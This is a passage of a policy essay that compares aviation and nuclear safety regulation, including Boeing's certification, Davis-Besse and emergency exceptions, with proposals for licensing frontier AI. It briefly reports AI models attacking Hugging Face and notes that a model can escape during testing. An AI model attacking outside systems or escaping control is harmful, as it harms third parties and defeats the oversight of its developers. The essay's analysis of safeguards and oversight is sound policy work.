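The FAA has also returned the final inspection of new aircraft to Boeing. It had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. If Boeing's inspectors had been more lenient, the FAA should have found more faults in its own weeks. After eight months the findings were comparable, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing took over the work completely. The test was sensible, but Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing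 the results, and they may be less careful now that the comparison is over.

| Measure | Began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the MAX | March 2019 | Over, after nearly two years |
| FAA issues Boeing's airworthiness certificates | 2019 (MAX), 2022 (787) | Boeing has issued them all since July 2026 |
| Monthly limit on MAX production | January 2024, at 38 | 47 |
| Boeing's authority to certify on the FAA's behalf | Renewed May 2025 | Runs for three years from renewal |
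| Criminal charge | January 2021 | Dismissed; appeal failed |

The FAA now appears to delegate less of the most important design work. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

A regulator can cap production more easily than it can revoke a certificate. The FAA could close a small repair shop without much disruption. But revoking Boeing's production certificate would leave airlines without new Boeing aircraft and put many thousands of jobs at risk, so Boeing's executives could reasonably doubt that the FAA would do it. A cap hurts the company without closing it, and the FAA can relax it in steps as the factory improves.

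The limit can also be expensive. If each MAX brings in $55 million, an invented but plausible figure, building five more a month would add $275 million in monthly revenue. Much of this revenue would only be delayed, because Boeing had more than 6,200 aircraft on order in April and customers would mostly have to wait. Even so, a company short of cash has a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors.

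### The end of the criminal case

The Justice Department separately charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case on condition that the company reformed. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department declared in May 2024, four months after the panel blew out, that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

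Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the deal as contrary to the public interest. In May 2025 prosecutors offered to drop the charge if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and made further reforms. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he thought he had no authority to refuse. According to the Insurance Journal (2026), he said the settlement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers.

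The victims' families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the appeals court declined to rehear the case in May. Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement, but the threat is less convincing the second time because Boeing broke the first agreement and never stood trial. As with the bet in Schelling's example, the penalty was open to negotiation. At the price assumed above, the $1.1 billion is about what Boeing would earn by building five more MAXs a month for four months.

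### What AI developers could borrow

The reporting rules would be the easiest to copy. Anthropic already accepts anonymous reports from its staff and passes them to its board. A legislature could require every large developer to send its regulator a summary twice a year, as aircraft manufacturers must. It could also copy the FAA's broad definition of a hazard. Most incident categories in the American state AI laws require an injury or worse, whereas an airline must address conditions that could foreseeably lead to one. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to assess the suspicious activity its staff noticed in June 2026, weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face.

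An AI developer could name an accountable executive now. Under the FAA's definition, that person must control the budget and staff, so it would normally be the chief executive. A safety officer who only shares in release decisions would not qualify. The chief executive could still accept a risk, but could not blame the safety team for it afterwards.

A regulator could also adapt the production cap. After a serious incident, for example, it might limit a developer's new model to a million users until inspectors had checked the repairs, then raise the limit in steps. The European Commission can already do this, but no American state can under its frontier AI law. The cap would work less well against dangers inside the company, since a model can escape during testing, before it has any customers.

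Will Hunt drew lessons for AI from aviation in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020). He found little sign that aviation companies were sacrificing safety in a race to adopt AI, which he attributed partly to strict regulation. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, is more doubtful about transferring the methods of such industries to general-purpose models. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that engineers can assess a system's risk only for a defined use and setting. These are easier to define for an airliner, which has a known range of speeds, altitudes and weights, than for a chatbot, whose users may ask it for a poem, a legal opinion or a computer virus.

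This makes it hard to agree on tests. Aviation engineers could compare the Boeing pilot's ten seconds with an accepted assumption of four seconds. Anthropic's biology tests did not give such a clear answer. Even an agreed test would not be enough, because Boeing could lawfully withhold the pilot's result from the FAA. A regulator would also need a right to see unfavourable results.

AI developers also have too few comparable cases to measure the risk of a catastrophe. If an airline industry completes three million flights without a crash, the risk per flight is very probably below one in a million. If developers had released 30 powerful models without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 10 percent per release, because at that level 30 safe releases in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). This calculation also assumes that every release is equally dangerous,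 but newer models can do more than older ones. Aviation has a similar difficulty with new designs. The MAX had been carrying passengers for only 17 months when the first one crashed.

American AI developers have no safety certificate to lose, since the statements they must file in New York and Illinois involve no inspection of their models. Congress could create one, but the agency that issued it would probably delegate much of the testing to the developers, whose staff know the models best. The employees who did the testing would need protection from the kind of pressure Boeing's representatives described, and a way to report to the agency without going through their managers.

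## Nuclear power: operating limits written into the licence

Nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency with up to five commissioners. The licence sets limits on pressure and temperature, lists the safety equipment that must be working, and requires the operator to shut the reactor down when it cannot meet these terms. This leaves the operator less freedom than an American airline, which decides for itself which risks to accept, within a process that federal rules require it to have.

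### Limits and the duty to shut down

A company that wants a licence first analyses how its plant would behave in accidents such as a broken coolant pipe. It derives operating limits, called technical specifications, from this analysis and proposes them to the NRC. Once approved, they become an attachment to the licence, as the NRC explains. For example, if the analysis assumes that pressure in the cooling system never exceeds 1,325 pounds per square inch, the licence sets that pressure as the limit.

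The company therefore drafts its own rules, as an AI developer does, but an agency has to approve them. Braithwaite proposed this approval step in 1982, and the American state AI laws leave it out.

Section 50.36 of the federal nuclear regulations, which eCFR's *Technical specifications* reproduces, requires several kinds of limit:

| Kind | What it sets | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
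| Safety limit | A value, such as a maximum pressure, that protects the barriers holding in radioactive material | Shut down if the reactor exceeds it, and restart only when the NRC agrees |
| Safety system setting | The value at which automatic equipment steps in | Tell the NRC if the equipment does not work as required, and take appropriate action, which may mean shutting down |
| Limiting condition for operation | The least equipment that must be in working order | Shut down, or follow a remedy that the specifications allow |
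| Surveillance requirement | Tests and inspections of the equipment | Carry them out |

After a breach of a safety limit, the plant's managers cannot restart the reactor on their own authority, even if they are certain that they have found and fixed the cause.

### A backup pump fails

Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core if a pipe broke. During a routine test, one of them does not start. The plant is running normally and nobody is in danger, but its limiting condition requires both pumps because the safety analysis assumes that one piece of equipment may fail when it is needed. The NRC explained in a letter to operators that the limits generally preserve this protection against a single failure by requiring every redundant component to work.

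A typical specification gives the operator 72 hours to repair such a pump. If the pump is still broken after that, the operator has six more hours to stop the nuclear reaction, and must then cool the reactor down further. The operator must do this even if the spare part will arrive a day later and waiting for it with the reactor running would bring in $1.2 million, which is what a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a day at $50 per megawatt-hour.

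The 72-hour limit balances the risk of running with one pump against the cost and strain of shutting down for every small repair. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an accident that needs a pump happens once in 1,000 years, and that the remaining pump would fail one time in 100. During a three-day repair, the chance of having the accident and no working pump is about 1 in 12 million. If the plant kept postponing the repair for a year, the chance would rise to 1 in 100,000.

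If the second pump fails on Wednesday, the operator can no longer rely on the 72 hours. One plant's specifications, in the NRC's files, cover situations that the individual limits do not. The operator must immediately bring the reactor to hot shutdown, in which the reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot, and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours unless it corrects the problem.

The plant manager cannot change the 72-hour limit or exempt the plant from it, although the NRC has separate rules for emergencies and for changes that need no prior approval. The easier way to avoid the limit is to reinterpret it. If the pump starts but vibrates badly, a senior operator on shift normally judges whether it still counts as working. If the operator decides it does, the 72 hours never start. The operator holds a personal licence from the NRC and could lose it for a dishonest answer.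 A licence like this would give an employee a strong reason to refuse an improper order, but no AI company's safety officer has one.

### Automatic shutdown

Some faults develop too quickly for a person to handle, so each reactor has a protection system that shuts it down when a measurement reaches a set value. Under section 50.36, the operator must choose that value so that the system corrects the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. A plant with a pressure limit of 1,325 psi might run at about 1,000 psi and set the automatic shutdown at 1,050 psi, because pressure can keep rising for the few seconds the control rods take to enter the core and stop the reaction.

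In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. To stop the reactor, the protection system cuts the current to the magnets and the rods fall. The reactor also stops if the magnets or the protection system lose power.

The shutdown system commonly has four sensors for each measurement and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem, so one faulty sensor can neither trigger a shutdown nor prevent one. If each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a real problem, and the failures are independent, the system misses it only when at least three sensors fail, which happens about 4 times in a million. As with the keyholders in a 3-of-5 lock, this calculation doesn't hold if one cause can disable several sensors at once.

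### Inspectors and rival operators

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They are federal employees with free access to the site, and the agency moves them after seven years at most so that they don't become too attached to the people they inspect. An AI developer's outside reviewers usually review a particular model or report and see only what the developer has agreed to show them.

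The industry also inspects itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American power companies realised that another accident at any plant could close all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other power companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The public does not see the grades, but the chief executives see one another's at a private annual meeting. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the power companies own jointly, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

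Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that its operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning assessment of their management, and the company's top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to close a plant. If an AI industry body had no regulator behind it, managers could probably ignore its criticism even when it was accurate, as Peach Bottom's managers did before 1987.

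### Davis-Besse and the order to shut down

In 2001 the NRC had to decide whether to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep running. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. Earlier that year, inspections had revealed cracked nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape.

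GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative agency of Congress, describes how, in August 2001, the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to close the plant for refuelling anyway.

The evidence against waiting was considerable. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leakage from this part of the reactor. But in what GAO called a Catch-22, the NRC believed it could not order a shutdown for breach of the specifications without direct proof of a leak, and nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running.

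The staff looked for another legal basis and drafted an order saying the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance on when to close a plant, so they borrowed five safety principles the agency used to judge licence changes. In mid-September they found that Davis-Besse failed four of the five. The draft order went to the commissioners on 21 November.

At the end of the month the NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order. One of its officials later called the measures "window dressing", because lowering the temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would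 hardly slow a crack. The NRC staff did value having an operator assigned to emergency cooling, but learned after approving the plan that this person would also have other duties.

The NRC also relied on a risk estimate, which put the chance of a nozzle failure that caused a serious leak at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the core at about 1 in 370. Together, these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year, or roughly 1 in 140,000 for the extra weeks. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. GAO also said that the risk exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted, but the NRC (2004) called this claim factually incorrect.

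FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February as agreed. On 7 March 2002 it discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in the water leaking from the cracked nozzles had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot. The lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and a meltdown would have been likely if the backup systems had also failed.

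### Cost, proof and penalties

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was due in large part to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of shutting down early. He also found that the agency seemed to have informally set an unreasonably high standard by requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant.

The commissioners rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for them that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in the short delay. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. The commissioners accepted, though, that the staff should have recorded their reasons earlier and understood FirstEnergy's measures better.

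GAO could not settle the dispute about cost because it found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the inspector general's claim. The NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it sent FirstEnergy its assessment a year late.

Meserve is right that the staff correctly predicted the cracks. But there was still a case for inspecting on time, because the staff could not see the lid and an inspection can reveal problems that no one has thought of. Their risk estimate of 1 in 18,500 covered a nozzle blowing out but gave no weight to a hole in the lid, so the figure, though precise, left out a risk that mattered to the decision.

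The inspector general also noticed that no scientific analysis supported the 31 December deadline, which the NRC had chosen because it gave plants a practical five months to prepare. The staff had no good answer when asked why 31 December was any safer than 1 January. Every fixed limit has this problem, including the four weeks in a developer's testing rule. Someone who wants an exception can always show that one more day makes little difference, so an agency has to be willing to defend a limit even though its exact value is somewhat arbitrary.

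Inspectors had earlier known of acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with them, but did not recognise what these meant. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less often. In a later memorandum, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004), the inspector general repeated the phrase "institutional failure" to describe the NRC's conduct during the plant's refuelling in 2000.

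The technical specifications were part of the problem. They allowed leaks from unidentified sources of up to one gallon a minute, a limit the NRC had based on the technology available in 1973. The leak that damaged the reactor's lid was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit, so an operator could comply while the acid kept corroding the lid.

In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then the largest in its history, and FirstEnergy paid it. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid. Juries later convicted two former employees, who received probation and small fines. The NRC did not let the plant restart until March 2004, and the closure cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity, some 18 times the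 fine and the settlement together.

In November 2001 the NRC thought it had to prove that the reactor was unsafe, but once the reactor had closed and the cavity had been discovered, FirstEnergy had to satisfy the NRC that it was safe, which took two years. After the episode the NRC trained its inspectors to detect corrosion and leaks, and changed how it reviewed whether operators were putting safety first. But in 2004 it rejected GAO's recommendation to write guidance on when to shut down a plant.

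### Chernobyl and Fukushima

FirstEnergy left its reactor's automatic protections on, but the operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, disabled some of theirs on 26 April 1986 to finish a delayed test of the plant's electrical supply. They had turned off the emergency cooling system, blocked signals that would have shut the reactor down, and kept it running with fewer control rods in the core than the rules required.

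The first international account of the Chernobyl accident, in 1986, mainly blamed the operators. INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the United Nations' nuclear agency, revised this view and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. The shutdown rods had tips that briefly increased the power as they entered the core, so they helped to set off the final surge when the operators pressed the emergency button. The group also found that the plant's procedures had allowed the operators to disable some of the protections they turned off, and that the missing emergency cooling had not affected the outcome. Chernobyl is therefore weaker evidence about disobedient operators than its reputation suggests. It does show that a crew able to turn off a protection may do so when it gets in the way of their work, and that an untested shutdown mechanism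 can make an accident worse.

Japan's parliament appointed a commission to investigate the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi after the tsunami of March 2011. Its July 2012 report called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but the regulator did not require TEPCO to prepare for one. The regulators had also asked the operators to write the justification for leaving long power failures out of the rules.

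TEPCO had helped to prevent a strict limit, so it did not need to evade one. This is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2012, Japan set up a new regulator outside the ministry that promoted the industry.

### How a president can change the regulator

American executives cannot override a reactor licence by themselves, but the president has considerable power over the agency that enforces it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress created the NRC in the 1970s by splitting an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that went partway back towards combining the two tasks. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the NRC's mission includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring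 reactor safety", and the agency must weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear energy alongside safety.

The order required the NRC to reorganise, cut staff and rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The agency must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on continued operation of an old one within a year. It loses fees if it is late, because the order caps what it can charge. The new regulations must also reduce "unnecessary burdens" when inspecting existing plants.

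The case for reform is serious. According to the order, only two of the reactors that the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and other sources of energy also harm people, for example through pollution. An agency that is held responsible only for accidents has little reason to consider what is lost when plants are not built. Congress had already told the agency in 2024 not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

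Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson was the first commissioner to be dismissed since the NRC began work in 1975 (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). He said the president had acted without cause and "contrary to existing law" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety*, 2025). A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). The American Nuclear Society (2025), which represents the profession and wants more reactors, objected that arbitrary removals would create uncertainty and could delay new reactors.

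On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that a president may dismiss the heads of multimember agencies without giving a cause. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence. Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to voters. On that view, nobody can hold an independent commission to account, which is the same complaint that critics make about Anthropic's trustees.

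A commissioner who votes to close a reactor against the president's wishes now risks dismissal. In 2001 FirstEnergy had to persuade the NRC's staff, but a company in the same position today could also appeal to the White House, which could replace the commissioners if they refused to give way.

By late 2026 the NRC was far along in rewriting its rules. A letter to its chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, counts 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The letter supports more efficient rules but questions whether the agency has studied the combined effect on safety. Its main concern is a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The chairman, Ho Nieh, responded to such criticism in POWER Magazine's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* (2026), saying that clear dose thresholds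 would replace vague expectations without lowering the standard. He has a point, since a number is harder to reinterpret than the word "reasonably". But a plant already below the threshold would have less reason to reduce doses further.

Other proposals affect new and existing reactors. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page rewrite of the licensing rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a further proposal in September would reduce routine reporting and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on operating plants.

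The NRC has completed some of the changes. In October it finalised a rule that aims to finish most contested licensing hearings in about a year, when they often used to take several. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) notes that applicants must still meet the same safety standards. In November the agency announced a rule that limits reviews by its independent committee of reactor experts to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman endorsed the change. Davis-Besse is a reason for caution about narrowing these reviews, because its design was old and familiar and the NRC had stopped looking closely.

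In July 2026, the regulations still required a plant to shut down when a limiting condition was not met. The plant manager with the broken pump is therefore as tightly bound as before, as long as the people at the NRC are willing to enforce the limit.

### Licensing frontier AI

A reactor's owner must convince the NRC that the reactor is safe before running it, and the reactor stays off if the evidence is unclear. American AI developers can train, release and sell a model without first convincing anyone that it is safe, even when the evidence is unclear.

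Several people proposed AI licences in 2023, but Congress has not created a licensing regime. Sam Altman told a Senate committee that May that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), considered licences for deploying the most capable models and perhaps for training them, but warned that licensing could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies.

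In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published that June, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the cost of training a model of given ability keeps falling, so a growing number of people could build one without permission. They also argued that a licence would concentrate the industry in a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect a great many products at once. The first objection is weaker for a licence that covers only the largest training runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide. But as training costs fall, such a licence would delay the spread of a dangerous ability more than prevent it.

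Critics also suspect that established companies support licensing because they can afford the lawyers and their smaller rivals can't. Fukushima suggests that developers could come to write the agency's reasons for it, especially if they employed most of the people who understood the models. A government that sees AI as vital to national strength could also tell the licensing agency to hurry, as the NRC's experience since 2025 suggests.

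Deciding what to write in an AI licence is also difficult. Operators can read a reactor's pressure from a gauge, and they and the NRC agree on what the number means. But Anthropic's biology tests could not establish whether its models were dangerous, and METR and Anthropic interpreted the evidence on automated research differently. An agency that had to prove danger before it could stop a model would often be in the same position as the NRC in November 2001.

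Limiting conditions suggest a partial solution because they mostly concern whether safeguards are working, which is much easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. An AI licence could require that classifiers for biological weapons screen at least 99.9 percent of requests to a model. If coverage fell below that, the developer would have four hours to restore it or take the model offline. Similar limits could cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company or the logs of who has used the model's weights. Inspectors could check each of these without determining what the model can do.

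Such limits would still need regular revision. An operator could meet them by running a classifier on every request, even if the classifier missed the dangerous ones, just as a reactor leaking less than a gallon a minute can be within its limit and still be unsafe. A licence would therefore have to require tests of the classifiers against new methods of attack, and let the agency tighten the limits when the classifiers fail them.

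## Rules for exceptions and amendments

Until 1983, American reactor licences allowed no exceptions, even to prevent an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed the danger of this. The reactor had tanks of water under nitrogen pressure, which empty into the core when the pressure there falls. During the accident, the crew needed to shut off these tanks while the core pressure was still high, to keep nitrogen out of the core. The plant's technical specifications prohibited this, and nobody had foreseen the need for it when the plant got its licence. When the NRC proposed an emergency exception in 1982, it admitted that absolute compliance could be a "barrier to effective protective action" and that operators were understandably reluctant to break their licences.

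### For and against exceptions

Rules should allow for exceptions and amendments partly because emergencies happen, and partly because people write rules early, when they know least. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, mention that Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to details of the railways and telegraphs. They argue that a rigid constitution may work well while conditions change slowly, but badly once they change fast. By that reasoning, rigid rules are a poor fit for AI, since a developer's best test can be out of date within months.

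The case against exceptions is that people under pressure will use any exception they have. If Ulysses had told his crew to keep him tied "unless I am certain it is safe", he would have gone free, because the song would have made him certain.

Suppose a company plans 100 launches, and a real emergency justifies skipping the outside tests in one of them. In another 24, the executives are under heavy commercial pressure, and half the time they wrongly convince themselves that there is an emergency. They will then use the exception 13 times, 12 of them wrongly. If an outsider must also agree, and judges 90 percent of claims correctly, the wrong uses fall to about one, and the real emergency claim still has a 90 percent chance of approval. These numbers are invented, but when real emergencies are rare, even a modest rate of self-deception will produce most of the claims.

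The odds that executives will misuse an exception also depend on what it permits. If it only lets them delay a launch, executives who want to launch have no motive to invent an emergency.

### Breaking a rule in the air or in a control room

In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, section 91.3 of the aviation regulations lets the pilot break any rule in Part 91, which contains the general flight rules, "to the extent required to meet that emergency" (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*). A pilot with smoke in the cockpit can descend at once without waiting for clearance, but cannot break a rule that has nothing to do with landing safely. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who departs from a clearance must tell air traffic control as soon as possible. The pilot must send the FAA a written report only if the agency asks for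 one.

These conditions are light for such a broad power, but tolerable, partly because an unplanned landing usually costs the airline money, so there is little to gain from faking an emergency. Pilots also normally share the danger with their passengers, although the regulations give drone pilots on the ground the same authority.

In 1983, reactor crews gained permission to depart from their plant's licence in an emergency. Under the current eCFR text of section 50.54(x), the action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no equally protective action within the licence may be "immediately apparent". Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the action beforehand. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had asked for this approval requirement because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the limits.

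The NRC decided not to require its own staff's agreement. Requiring it would have shifted responsibility for safety from the company to the agency, and the officials on site might not have been qualified to judge. The 1982 proposal required the company to telephone the agency, and to do so before acting if time allowed. The agency would then review the decision and punish the company only if the decision had been unreasonable in the circumstances. The NRC also said the exception was not for cases where there was time to amend the licence.

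The weak point is who can approve a departure from the rules. In *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft of guidance to plants, the NRC explained that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available, and that these managers need not hold an operator's licence or consult anyone who does. The agency considered an industry template stricter than the rule because it required the emergency director to get a licensed operator's approval. A manager with no licence to lose can therefore take the decision away from a licensed operator. The eCFR text of the rules for newer reactor designs repeats the exception, and again sets approval by a licensed operator only as the minimum.

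### Changing a plant without permission

Most changes to a plant have nothing to do with emergencies, and the NRC would be overwhelmed if it had to approve each one. Section 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* reproduces, lets a company make some of them on its own. It may not alter the technical specifications this way, and it needs a licence amendment if the change meets any of eight criteria. Four concern more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction that the plant's safety analysis already covers. The others are:

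- a possible accident of a new type
- a possible malfunction with a new result
- a change to, or breach of, a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- a departure from the approved method of evaluation

Suppose a plant wants to replace the separate controls on its two emergency pumps with identical software. The new controls may be more reliable on an ordinary day, but one programming error could now stop both pumps. If the safety analysis doesn't cover that result, the plant needs the NRC's approval.

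The criterion on methods matters most for AI. Without it, a company whose change failed the safety analysis could switch to a more lenient analysis and pass. An AI developer could do the same by replacing a difficult hazard test with an easier one.

The company's own engineers apply the criteria. They must write down why the change needs no amendment, and the company must send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. Small changes may add up, because each new evaluation starts from a safety analysis that includes the earlier changes. If 20 changes each raised the same risk by 5 percent, and each counted as minimal, the risk would end up about 2.7 times as high.

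### Which way an exception points

The two emergency rules let people break a rule to protect someone. Section 50.59 is looser because it allows a minimal loss of safety, but anything worse must go to the regulator. The limits on working hours at nuclear plants, as published by FindLaw, follow the same pattern. A plant may waive the limits if a manager finds this necessary to prevent or mitigate a condition adverse to safety, or to keep the site secure, so wanting to finish a job sooner would not qualify. A supervisor must also assess the tired employee face to face.

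Some nuclear exceptions serve other purposes, but the operator cannot grant them to itself. If a licence limit would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety, the NRC can agree not to enforce it for a specified period, though it can still penalise whatever failure put the plant in that position. Paragraph (dd) of section 50.54 lets a plant depart from its licence for national security, but only in an emergency that Congress or the president has established.

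Competitor clauses let an AI developer relax its safeguards because a rival has. These clauses can reduce safety, and the company that benefits decides when to use them, a combination that the rules discussed here avoid. Defenders would reply that the public is worse off if careful developers fall behind, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause.

That may be true, but the argument would fail the reactor test. A senior operator can see that shutting off a tank will keep nitrogen out of the core, but whether a weaker safeguard today will make the world safer depends on how rivals, governments and customers behave over months or years. A rival's launch also leaves time to consult outsiders, so it is a reason to propose an amendment rather than to use an emergency power.

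### Tools for slowing an amendment

Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary decision. Norway's constitution of 1814 does this in several ways. A member of parliament must propose an amendment after one general election, and parliament announces it in print. Parliament votes on it only after the next election, so voters have a chance to remove the amendment's supporters first. Two-thirds of parliament must then agree. No amendment may contradict the constitution's principles or alter its spirit.

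American nuclear rules add a requirement for outside consent, but only for changes that weaken a safeguard. Under section 50.55 in the eCFR, a company building a reactor may revise its quality assurance programme and tell the NRC within 90 days, provided the revision doesn't reduce its commitments. If it does, the company must explain why the programme would still meet federal standards and get approval first. An AI framework could likewise let a developer add a test immediately but require outside consent to remove one. However, a change to the nuclear programme counts as approved if the NRC doesn't respond within 60 days, so a busy or intimidated regulator could let a weaker programme through by doing nothing.

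| Tool | What it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A temptation that will pass | Executives who plan ahead start the clock early |
| Public notice | Quiet weakening | Nobody who reads the notice can object effectively |
| Supermajority | A narrow or temporary majority | The voters all depend on the same person |
| Outside consent | A company judging its own case | The outsider is captured, or silence counts as consent |
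| Expiry date | A temporary exception that becomes permanent | Renewal becomes routine |

Expiry dates are useful on exceptions because the original rule returns if nobody acts. But an expiry date on the rule itself makes the rule easier to remove. If a testing requirement lapses after two years, its opponents only have to block the renewal.

### What happens to rules that are hard to change

Elkins and his co-authors studied 792 constitutional systems in independent countries from 1789 to 2006, of which 192 were still in force. They estimated that half of all constitutions last no more than 18 years and that only 19 percent last 50.

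Elkins and colleagues measured how easy each constitution was to amend by estimating how likely its procedure made an amendment in any given year. They based the estimate on features of the procedure, such as the majority required and the number of bodies that had to agree, and held other conditions at their average. A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

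In their explanation, a ruler who wants to do something the constitution forbids can comply, amend the text, obtain a convenient interpretation of it, or suspend or replace the whole document. If amendment is very difficult, replacement becomes more attractive. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures and instead oversaw new constitutions, in 1993 and 1999, that extended the presidential term.

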